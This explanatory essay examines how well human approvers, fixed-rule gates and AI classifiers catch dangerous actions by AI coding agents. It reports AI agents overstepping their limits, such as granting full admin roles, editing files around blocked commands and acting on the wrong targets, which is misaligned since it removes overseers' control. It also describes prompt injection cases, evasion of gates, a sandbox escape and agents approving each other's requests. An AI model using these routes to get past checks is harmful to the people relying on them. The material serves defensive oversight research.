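Whether a second look catches an honest mistake depends on why the first look missed it. In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe had volunteers search for a letter T among Ls and showed them each image twice without telling them which images were repeats. The share of targets missed both times should equal the product of the two miss rates if misses are random, or the lower of the two rates if people always miss the same targets.

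When the letters were clear, misses were almost entirely random, but when some letters were faint, the volunteers missed many of the same ones again. Li and her colleagues tested one person looking twice, but the distinction also applies to two people. A second look is good at catching a lapse of attention but much less useful when the problem is hard to recognise.

Citigroup's payment to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon is an expensive example. In August 2020, the bank meant to send them about $7.8 million in loan interest. According to Judge Jesse Furman's 2021 decision in the resulting lawsuit, the bank's software could make this payment only by treating the whole loan as repaid and diverting the principal to an internal account. Staff had to fill in three fields on the screen to divert the principal, but they filled in only one.

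Citigroup required three people to handle a 2020 interest payment to Revlon's lenders. A contractor entered it, a second contractor reviewed it, and a senior manager at the bank gave final approval. All three believed that setting one field in the software was enough to keep the loan principal in the bank. The software warned that funds would leave the bank but did not give the amount, and the interest was supposed to leave. Citigroup sent the lenders nearly $900 million, mostly its own money. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million until an appeals court ruled for the bank in 2022.

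All three people misunderstood the screen in the same way, including the approver, who checked that the principal was going to the internal account. Nothing suggests that they were careless, and a fourth person with the same training would probably have approved it as well. If three people each missed 40% of such errors independently, only 6.4% would get past all of them, but that calculation doesn't apply to a shared misunderstanding. A line reading "$900 million will leave the bank" would have given any of them a chance to catch the error.

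Citigroup made a larger error in April 2024, which the Financial Times reported in February 2025. An employee trying to release payments worth $280 used a rarely needed backup screen, where the amount field already contained 15 zeros that the user had to delete. The bank credited a customer's account with $81 trillion. Both the employee and the official who checked the payment missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment was posted. The bank reversed the credit some hours later, and no money left Citigroup.

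The third employee caught the error only after the credit had gone through, and was not another approver of the same form. That employee was looking at the bank's balances, where a mistake larger than the bank itself was hard to overlook. Seeing different information may have mattered more than having an extra person check.

### Applying this to servers

The exact catch rates from these studies do not apply to server administration. A nurse at a bedside compares a syringe with a chart, perhaps while a patient waits in pain. A database engineer can take ten minutes to run a query and see who last wrote to a table, and she can have the gate list what a command would delete. If she uses these advantages, she could have a higher catch rate than the nurses.

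Whether a check is independent or primed probably matters just as much on a server. An approval gate can require the maker and checker to use separate accounts, but it can't ensure that the checker judges the request independently. A request that begins "removing an unused table" primes the checker, just as a nurse does by announcing the dose. The checker could instead see the table's name and recent activity first, say whether anyone still uses it, and only then see the maker's reason.

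A checker from the maker's own team knows the system but may share the team's false beliefs, as at Citigroup, while one from another team may not know enough to refuse anything. In the nurses' trial, a second check did not help the least experienced nurses. For deleting a shop's old orders, a good choice might be an accountant who uses the data, supported by an engineer who can confirm what the command does, because neither would simply repeat the maker's check.

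## Do people who approve an agent's actions check them?

Most people who approve an AI agent's actions are the users who launched it, and they answer its requests while trying to finish something else. The most direct test of how well they check is an experiment on 1,053 paid testers, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The article announced that an automated classifier would take over most approvals from users of the company's coding agent, and it defended the change partly with this experiment.

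### One dangerous command

A research vendor hired the testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They worked in an environment that existed only for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved.

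Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier, a model that reviews each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers approved. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands it missed, about 5%. If the same testers had reviewed everything the classifier let through, and had behaved the same way, the catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

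Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's prompts. The groups differ, but the comparison suggests that by the fiftieth prompt, testers were little more likely to refuse a clearly dangerous command than users are to refuse a routine one. Some of the decline may have occurred because testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. The vendor's choice of when to plant the command may also have contributed, but Anthropic does not explain how that choice was made.

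The experiment could understate or overstate how well people check at work. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so some may have approved a command on the study's machine that they would have rejected on their own. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful, and the command was plainly dangerous, while the danger of the script that followed Windows junctions into a developer's live files was much harder to recognise.

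Each of the 1,053 testers saw only one planted command. This gives an average with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way, but it can't show how individuals differ. One tester in seven may always read the prompt, or every tester may read about one prompt in seven. A company choosing approvers could pick out reliable readers only in the first case.

Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it published the result to justify changing it. The article does not list the dangerous commands, describe the testers' experience, or report how many harmless commands they refused. Outsiders therefore can't judge how obvious the danger was, or how much of the 13.6% came from people who refused commands more or less at random.

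The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval requests wear people down, but pointed out that the classifier would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about prompt injection, though he did not dispute the result for human testers. Nobody appears to have published a replication.

In the most similar independent experiment, people refused much more often. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports on 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action refused those seven in 142 of 238 decisions (60%).

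Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, the whole study took about 11 minutes, and two in five actions were out of bounds, so participants had neither the time nor much reason to start approving without reading. The actions were also milder than the command in Anthropic's experiment, which a user would have had little reason to want. Participants refused 79% of the time when the assistant asked to post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% of the time when it asked to call the airport to confirm a flight. Someone who approved the call may simply have thought it was a good idea, so the 60% partly reflects participants' preferences. The experiments suggest that people can reject an agent's requests when the requests are few and readable, but often don't when a dangerous command appears among many technical prompts.

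### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from approving many requests, nearly all of them harmless. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrated the proportions with a snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. All but 720 stayed inside a sandbox and needed no approval. Manual approval would have interrupted a user for each of those 720, of which OpenAI's automated reviewer rejected seven. People tend to miss what they rarely see, and if the reviewer's judgement was right, a user would have had to answer about 100 harmless requests for each one worth stopping.

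In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

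Of the respondents, 76.6% said they checked a request more closely if it would write or delete something or raise the agent's privileges. That is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it is hard to reconcile with 86% of testers approving a clearly dangerous command. People may overstate their own care, or they may intend to check risky requests but miss some, because they have to read a prompt before they can tell that it deserves a closer look. The 56.1% of respondents who said they would never grant an agent root access or let it use sudo may find that simpler rule easier to keep, since the word "sudo", at least, is easy to spot in a command.

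Developers who review code carefully do not reliably take the same care with approvals. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, including destructive or privileged commands. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. Reviewing code does not make up for a careless approval, because a command can delete a database without leaving any trace in the code.

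Developers who inspected diffs, which show what a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve destructive or privileged commands without examining them closely. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, a necessary check because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more prompts without close review. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving most types of action without close review more often than others did. These findings suggest that a training course would be a weak remedy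 for approval fatigue, but they don't prove that warnings are useless, because the sample was not random and people described their own behaviour.

Cutting the number of prompts, the more obvious remedy, did not help in Yan's experiment. In one group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and asked the participant about the other ten. These participants refused 54% of the out-of-bounds actions, slightly less than the people who answered all 18 prompts. Eighteen prompts are too few to tire anyone, so the experiment can't show what happens when a company cuts 700 requests to ten. But it does give a reason not to assume that people will check the remaining requests more carefully.

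### Commands and plans

Anthropic's usage data show that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts for individual actions, such as running a command, but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

A 97% approval rate could come from careful checking, since a perfect checker would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in 1,000 were dangerous. The planted command is better evidence because the right answer was known. Still, people refused 3% of one kind of request and 39% of another, so they are clearly willing to say no to the agent. That makes general laziness or blind trust a less likely reason for approving commands.

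The amount of work each approval covers could explain the contrast. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so the user can compare it with what she wanted. She also usually sees it before the work starts, when changing direction is easy. A command comes up in the middle of the work and may be one of dozens that hour. To judge it, she has to work out what it would do and whether that serves her purpose. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers most often stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a bad approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A plan can reveal the first three problems early.

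Users might also reject plans more often than single steps because a plan contains more to object to. Suppose a user objects to 3% of steps, whether she sees them singly or in a plan, and rejects the whole plan if she objects to any step. If her objections are independent, she will reject a 16-step plan about 39% of the time (1 − 0.97^16) without paying any more attention. Many rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, such as when a developer prefers a different software library. People may also ask for plans mainly when a task is important or unclear.

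Researchers could separate these explanations by giving two groups the same dangerous step, one as a command and the other inside a plan, and comparing how many people catch it. Until then, the 39% shows that users engage with plans, but not that they notice a harmful step in one.

Sometimes even reading a command carefully doesn't help the approver. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. The prompts showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files. In the paper's example, a request to run a Python script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Prompts like this need to include more information about the command's effect.

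### When a harmless step completes a forbidden task

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether a better prompt leads to better decisions. They were interested in cases where nothing in the request itself is wrong, and give this example:

1. A user gives an agent two jobs: reconciling invoices from suppliers, and sending the totals, but no other figures, to an outside auditor.
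2. A note from a supplier contains a prompt injection. The agent follows it and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
3. The agent asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

An agent asks to send a file to an auditor. The user has allowed it to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. An approver who reads every word of the request still has no reason to refuse it. The request breaks the user's rule only because of what the agent put in the file earlier, and a conventional approval prompt doesn't show that.

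The researchers' alternative, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, keeps its own record of what the agent does and traces which data went into which file. When the agent asks to send report.csv, the screen shows a quote of the user's original restriction, the exact file and recipient, and the combined effect, which is that the auditor would receive an attachment the agent built from raw invoice rows. The approver can also inspect the supporting events. The screen does not label the transfer a violation, so the approver still has to compare it with the restriction.

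The record has to be independent of the agent because people are bad at noticing when an agent misleads them. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV steered a recruitment agent's recommendation. Only 8.6% of participants noticed any such deception, and technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios. An approver who relies on the agent's own account of its work is in much the same position, although these participants were not answering approval prompts.

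In the ledger study, 80 unpaid volunteers made 12 decisions each, or 960 in total. Half of the requests broke the user's rules. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces, so each row of this table is based on 240 decisions by 20 people.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
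| The same, with the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, with the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from giving people more facts. The rate fell from 55.0% with a conventional prompt to 32.5% with the full log, but decisions took more than twice as long.

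The ledger and the log contained the same facts, so comparing them isolates the value of organising those facts. Volunteers approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. Allowing for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The ledger's statement of consequences may have helped a great deal, or not at all. The evidence that it saved time is slightly better. The median decision was 5.4 seconds faster than with the log, and the interval (0.1 to 11.0 seconds) just excludes zero.

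Even with the ledger, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. For violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30 with either the ledger or the log. The study also assumed that the statement on the screen was correct. In a separate test, the software that generates these statements correctly flagged 107 of 120 violations, reported insufficient evidence for six and gave no warning about the other seven.

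How much time approval takes and how much legitimate work it blocks depend on how often the agent asks. If a user spent the ledger's 33 seconds on each of the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot, it would take her more than six and a half hours. If she also refused harmless requests as often as the volunteers did, she would block about 100 legitimate actions. Half a minute is trivial for one database deletion a week, and an engineer can ask again after a mistaken refusal.

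The idea applies to the kind of deletion that worried the shop. Suppose its agent removed backup 7731 an hour ago and now asks to delete orders_2019. A gate that described only the pending action would show the table's name and size. One built on the ledger's principle would also show that no copy of the 2019 orders will remain, and an approver can see why that matters without knowing how the database works.

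### The approvers nobody has tested

In all these experiments, the approver was the agent's user or a volunteer playing the user. None of them tested maker-checker approval by an independent colleague.

Pull request review is closer to maker-checker approval, because the reviewer need not be the person who launched the agent. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on GitHub in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest, and the people whose approvals rose most also tended to reduce their comments most.

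This looks like approval fatigue, but it could also be justified trust. The agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the agents' code. Later pull requests were not smaller, and approvals of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the period. Reviewers were therefore not growing more lenient about everything. Their median response time rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests waited longer in the queue. The approval rates are not comparable with Claude Code's 97%, because a GitHub reviewer can comment without approving or asking for changes.

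Unlike a typical pull request, a root-level request is rare and its effect may be permanent. No published study seems to have tested independent administrators on such requests. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems they examined request approval while the agent works, but only five of the 59 papers they reviewed covered that kind of approval.

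An independent administrator may do much better than 13.6%. Her own work doesn't depend on the agent finishing, and she may see a few requests a week instead of 50 in a session. Her own company's data is at stake, and her approvals are recorded under her name. But she knows less about the task than the person who launched the agent, and after a year of harmless requests she may expect the next one to be harmless too. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that professionals who rarely see violations may behave differently from their volunteers, who reviewed requests of which half were unsafe.

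Harmful requests are rare, so it is hard to measure how often approvers catch them. A company that planted one a month would have only 12 results after a year. If its approvers caught seven, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 85%. Several companies would have to plant similar requests and pool the results to determine whether independent approvers catch most dangerous root commands.

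## Can the checker be a program or another AI?

If people approve most of the dangerous commands an agent shows them, a company might reasonably use software to check the commands instead. The company could tell the agent to ask before doing anything dangerous, write fixed rules that run outside the agent, or have a second AI model review each action.

### Telling the agent to ask first

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) gave three models from different developers the same instruction to get explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model then considered 150 proposed operations five times each, and chose whether to run the operation, ask a human or refuse.

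Together the models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. Jing used the setting that should make a model's answers most repeatable, but the five answers to the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

The 78.1% overstates how badly the instruction failed. The prompt told the models to ask for approval, but Jing counted "ask a human" as permission, reasoning that an agent working alone or under an attacker's control might grant its own request. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% because it never refused anything, although it asked for approval in about a third of its calls. Harmless tasks made up a fifth of the calls, so even if Astra ran all of those without asking, it must also have run at least 59% of the other operations without asking. The instruction had some effect on Astra but didn't work reliably.

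### Fixed rules outside the agent

In the main experiment, Jing put software between the agent and the operating system. A gate checks each proposed action against a 17-rule policy, an executor runs whatever the gate permits, and a sandbox limits which files any command can change. Jing tried eight configurations, from no checks to the full system, on 313 cases. These included 54 harmless tasks and 117 workable attempts to evade the rules. Four of the configurations show the main steps:

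| Configuration | Evasion attempts that succeeded | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Simple rules applied to the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full gate, no sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full gate and sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The final drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%, came from the sandbox. A rule has to recognise a dangerous command, but an agent can write the same deletion in many ways. A sandbox limits what a command can reach, so the wording matters much less.

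The sandbox results come partly from a simplified model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran 94 of the evasion attempts against the real sandbox, 66 properly tested it, and five of those (7.6%) took effect. That rate is almost the same as the model's, but the model had predicted none of the five. One of them was an actual escape from the sandbox. The real sandbox still made a large difference. In a paired test of 88 attempts, it stopped 45 that went through without it.

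Jing again counted a request as executed if the gate referred it to a human, as though the approver said yes to everything. The experiment therefore does not measure human approval, and a careful approver might have lowered the 7.7%. The full system let through 23% of openly dangerous operations, counted the same way, and Jing's totals do not show how many of those were referred to a human.

The 11.1% is six harmless tasks, and the gate's own rules blocked none of them. Jing traces the problem to a temporary folder where the gate allowed writing but the sandbox did not. An administrator could probably avoid many such refusals by giving both the same list of writable folders.

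A gate is also software, and it can have bugs. Jing's tests exposed four defects that design review had missed. One made part of the gate crash, and because the gate treated a crash as a refusal, the system merely looked stricter. Another let an agent reuse an approval. Jing found such faults by running attacks, in some cases against a decoy file, and checking whether the file survived. A company that installs a gate should test it the same way.

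A more basic limitation of fixed rules is that someone has to write them in advance. A rule can protect every production table from deletion, but it can't determine whether an engineer who asked for a smaller storage bill would accept the loss of orders_2019. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on 69 families of server-administration tasks with harmless but incomplete instructions, and found consistent overstepping across agents and models, such as acting on the wrong target or going further than the user intended. Preventing this takes some judgement about what the user meant.

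### A second AI as the checker

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second Claude model, the classifier, acts as the checker. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier commands. Otherwise the agent could argue that a deletion was safe, or a prompt injection in a web page could mislead the checker as well as the maker. In Anthropic's tests, including the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far. When the classifier saw only the proposed actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

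This design limits what the classifier can check. In the shop's case, it could block the deletion of orders_2019 because the user had asked only for lower storage costs. It could not check whether the accountants still use the table, because it doesn't receive the results of database queries. If the user then told the agent to delete that table by name, the message could clear the block, even if the user was wrong about the table. The classifier mainly checks whether the user authorised an action, whereas an independent colleague can also ask whether the action is a good idea. Anthropic has since added a few facts to the classifier's input, such as whether a folder contains unsaved work, and companies can supply others.

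Some actions never reach the classifier. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, the user's own rules apply first, and then most file reads and most edits in the agent's working folder go ahead without review. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which by default blocks many actions, including deploying to production, mass-deleting from cloud storage and granting new permissions.

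When the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns which rule it broke and normally looks for another way to finish the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve the next action. In an automated run with nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. A person therefore gets involved mainly after repeated blocks, and won't see a dangerous command before it runs if the classifier wrongly allows it.

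Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to publish any code. The classifier then blocks actions that would break the limit. But the software condenses older messages in a long session, and the limit can be lost in the process. Anthropic recommends a fixed "deny" rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee. A code freeze like the one Jason Lemkin declared on Replit would need such a rule.

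### Why the classifier's miss rates range from 7% to 81%

Anthropic first tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. It missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated the user's words as authorising more than they did. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

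The 17% also reflects a choice to limit interruptions. The classifier's first step, a quick yes-or-no check, missed only 6.6% of the dangerous actions but would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second check of the flagged actions cut those false alarms to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to attacks that Apollo had kept secret from Anthropic. The new version caught about half of the secret attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

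Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much higher rate in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, where auto mode allowed 115 of 142 unsafe actions, or 81.0%. They wrote 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Some gave an exact target, while others were only hints that an old job "could use attention". Each test system also contained similar items that the agent was supposed to leave alone. In total, the agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, including the 142 unsafe ones.

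Part of the problem was that 51 of the unsafe actions were edits to files in the project folder, which skip the classifier. The test systems kept their lists of jobs and stored files in that folder, and when the agent could not find the usual command, it edited the list instead. The classifier reviewed the other 91 unsafe actions and allowed 64 of them (70.3%). It also blocked 31.9% of the safe actions it reviewed.

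| Test | Dangerous actions | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early version | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, all unsafe actions | 142 on ambiguous tasks | 81% |
| Ji and colleagues, only those the classifier reviewed | 91 on ambiguous tasks | 70% |
| Anthropic, with paid testers | 1,053 planted commands | 11% |
| Anthropic, with Apollo Research | Synthetic attacks | 7% |

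The rates differ mostly because the tests contain different dangers. A command that sends passwords to a stranger looks suspicious no matter who asked for it, but cancelling a colleague's job looks the same as cancelling the user's own, and the classifier may have only a vague message to tell them apart. Ji and colleagues deliberately filled their test with such cases, and they say their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%.

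The stress test is also partly out of date. It covered auto mode as it worked in April 2026, with one agent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context and moved it to a newer model by default. The classifier's current rules also cover some of the situations in the test, such as a command on a shared computing cluster that affects more than the job the user named. But most edits in the working folder still skip the classifier, so at companies that manage servers by editing files, a reviewer may see a change only when the agent tries to publish or deploy it. Nobody appears to have rerun the test on the newer version.

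### Evidence from real use

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions it examined, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. It counted harm as serious if it scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is the level of deleting rows from a production database.

This comparison has several selection problems. Anthropic examined only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. Many users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A model graded the harm, and Anthropic does not say how many sessions the model graded.

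Looking only at flagged sessions could reverse the ranking of the two modes. Suppose the safety systems flagged 10% of auto mode sessions and 3% of manual ones, and caught every case of serious harm. Serious harm would then have occurred in 0.24% of all auto mode sessions and 0.19% of all manual ones. These flagging rates are hypothetical because Anthropic does not publish the real ones.

In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to grant a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier blocked the action because the role allowed far more than the request called for. An attentive colleague would have refused it for the same reason. This shows that the classifier can catch attempts to grant too much access, but Anthropic chose the example, so it doesn't show how often the classifier catches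 them.

Anthropic's most impressive result comes from an evaluation it commissioned from an outside company, in which none of 720 prompt injection attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without auto mode. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) reports that an outside researcher later got past auto mode in most runs of some very small tests.

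### Do two models make the same mistakes?

The classifier and the agent it checks are both Claude models, so they may miss the same problems. A second model, like a second human checker, adds little if it misses whatever the first one missed.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore become better checkers but also make more similar mistakes.

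*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) expresses the overlap as a number of independent votes. If the errors of *k* models have an average correlation of *r*, the models count as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes. Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine models counted as only 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/*r*, or about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

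Choosing a checker from another developer helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, measured an error correlation of 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.34 between models of different families. By Kohli's formula, two models from the same family are worth 1.3 independent votes, and two from different families are worth 1.5. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models were worth 3.5 independent votes, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the random starting point of training did not eliminate the shared errors.

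Much of this research combines models by majority vote, but an approval gate does not have to. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%), but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A gate could use this by holding an action whenever any model objects. It would also hold more harmless actions, but a person could then review only the disputed ones.

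Exam questions are a poor substitute for approvals. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) reports a more relevant test, in which ten models reviewed finished code, half of it wrong. Overall they were right 53% of the time, when guessing would have scored about 50%. Seven lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. The errors were hard to spot because they came from agents that had submitted the work as complete, and judging code is different from judging whether someone authorised a deletion. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model that writes good code also reviews it well.

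The maker's description can also mislead an AI reviewer. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes faulty code that every model endorsed because a code comment and the change description both stated what the code was supposed to do. A nurse who hears the dose before checking it faces a similar problem. The example supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from the classifier.

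People and AI models seem to notice different things. *PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs that coding agents found with a list based on human work. For a typical type of bug, one run of an agent was about six times as likely to find a bug that another run had found as one on the human list. Other models also tended to find the bugs that the first agent found in every run. An AI checker and a human checker may therefore catch more together than two AI checkers would. But the human has to pay attention, and Anthropic's paid testers caught very few of the commands that the classifier missed.

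*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that companies should stop relying on humans to review AI-written code, because people cannot keep up with the volume or spot subtle errors by reading a list of changes. The argument is strong for a company whose agents write thousands of lines a day, but weaker for the occasional deletion of a database, where the main question may be whether anyone still needs the data.

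### Can agents approve one another?

Even a checker that makes different mistakes from the maker is no protection if the maker controls it. Jing cites an industry analysis that makes this point about separation of duties. Separation works among people because nobody can approve their own request, but agents can get around it by passing requests to each other. Giving each agent its own account does not prevent this if one agent can tell another what to approve.

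Claude Code's helper agents show how this could happen by accident. If the main agent started a helper and told it to delete a database, a checker that watched only the helper would see what looks like an instruction from the user, even though no person had asked for the deletion. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the helper starts, each of the helper's actions that would normally need review, and the helper's work at the end. It also reviews messages between agents, and by default it blocks an agent from approving its own pull request or merging one that no human has approved.

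A company that builds its own gate could record which person's task each agent is working on, and refuse to count an approval from any agent on the same task. GitHub already applies a similar rule to Copilot and its user. Jing's experiment excluded collusion between agents, so its 7.7% figure doesn't measure how well a gate would resist collusion.

### Where Anthropic still wants a person

Anthropic advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and tells them in its documentation not to use auto mode "as a replacement for review on sensitive operations". Its own paid testers mostly approved dangerous commands, so this advice makes more sense if a person reviews a few important actions instead of every command.

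Auto mode allows this division of work. A user can write an "ask" rule that always requires a human decision for a particular command, and leave the rest to the classifier. But the rule matches the command as written, so the agent could reach the same result with a command the rule doesn't cover. The person who decides is also still the agent's own user. A company that wants an independent colleague to decide has to put the approval gate on the server or cloud account itself.

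## Where do approvals add safety, and where do they only add friction?

Companies required approval for changes to their live systems long before AI agents existed. Many still use a change advisory board (CAB), a committee that reviews planned changes before engineers make them. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks and insurers, studied how well this works at 23 firms that together made more than a million changes in 2019. The boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year (FCA, *Implementing technology change*, 2021).

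Even a perfect board would have had a high approval rate, because only about 3.8% of major changes caused an incident. Boards that rejected nothing are harder to defend, since they approved every harmful change they reviewed. The average firm made roughly 3,000 major changes that year, and about 110 of them caused incidents.

Such a board may still have been useful. Engineers may prepare more carefully when they know a committee will question them, and a board can keep two teams from changing the same system on the same night. The FCA compares this coordinating role to flight control and doubts that it checks quality.

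Major changes caused incidents more than twice as often as changes in general (1.6%), despite the extra scrutiny. Firms call a change major when it is risky, so the higher rate does not mean the scrutiny was harmful. Emergency changes, which get a faster review, caused new incidents 1.5% of the time. The FCA points out that staff may not record a new incident when they already have one open, so this figure may understate the risk of a lighter review.

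### External approval and failure rates

DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a Google Cloud research programme, surveys software professionals about how their teams work. In its *State of DevOps 2019*, respondents whose organisations required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest of four performance groups, which DORA bases on speed and stability. DORA found no evidence that this kind of approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

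One sentence in the 2019 report describes heavyweight approval as "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would mean fewer failures, but this is probably a slip because the surrounding text argues the opposite. According to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, the 2018 book *Accelerate*, by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, found that external approval correlated with slower delivery but not with the failure rate.

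DORA's explanation is that slow approval makes teams save up changes and release them in larger batches. Suppose each change has a 1.6% chance of causing a failure, the average in the FCA's sample. If a team bundles 20 changes for the board's next meeting, the release has a 28% chance of containing at least one bad change (1 − 0.984^20), and engineers must then find which of the 20 caused the failure. The team would have made the same number of bad changes if it had released them one at a time. Part of the link between approval and failure could therefore come from counting failures per release.

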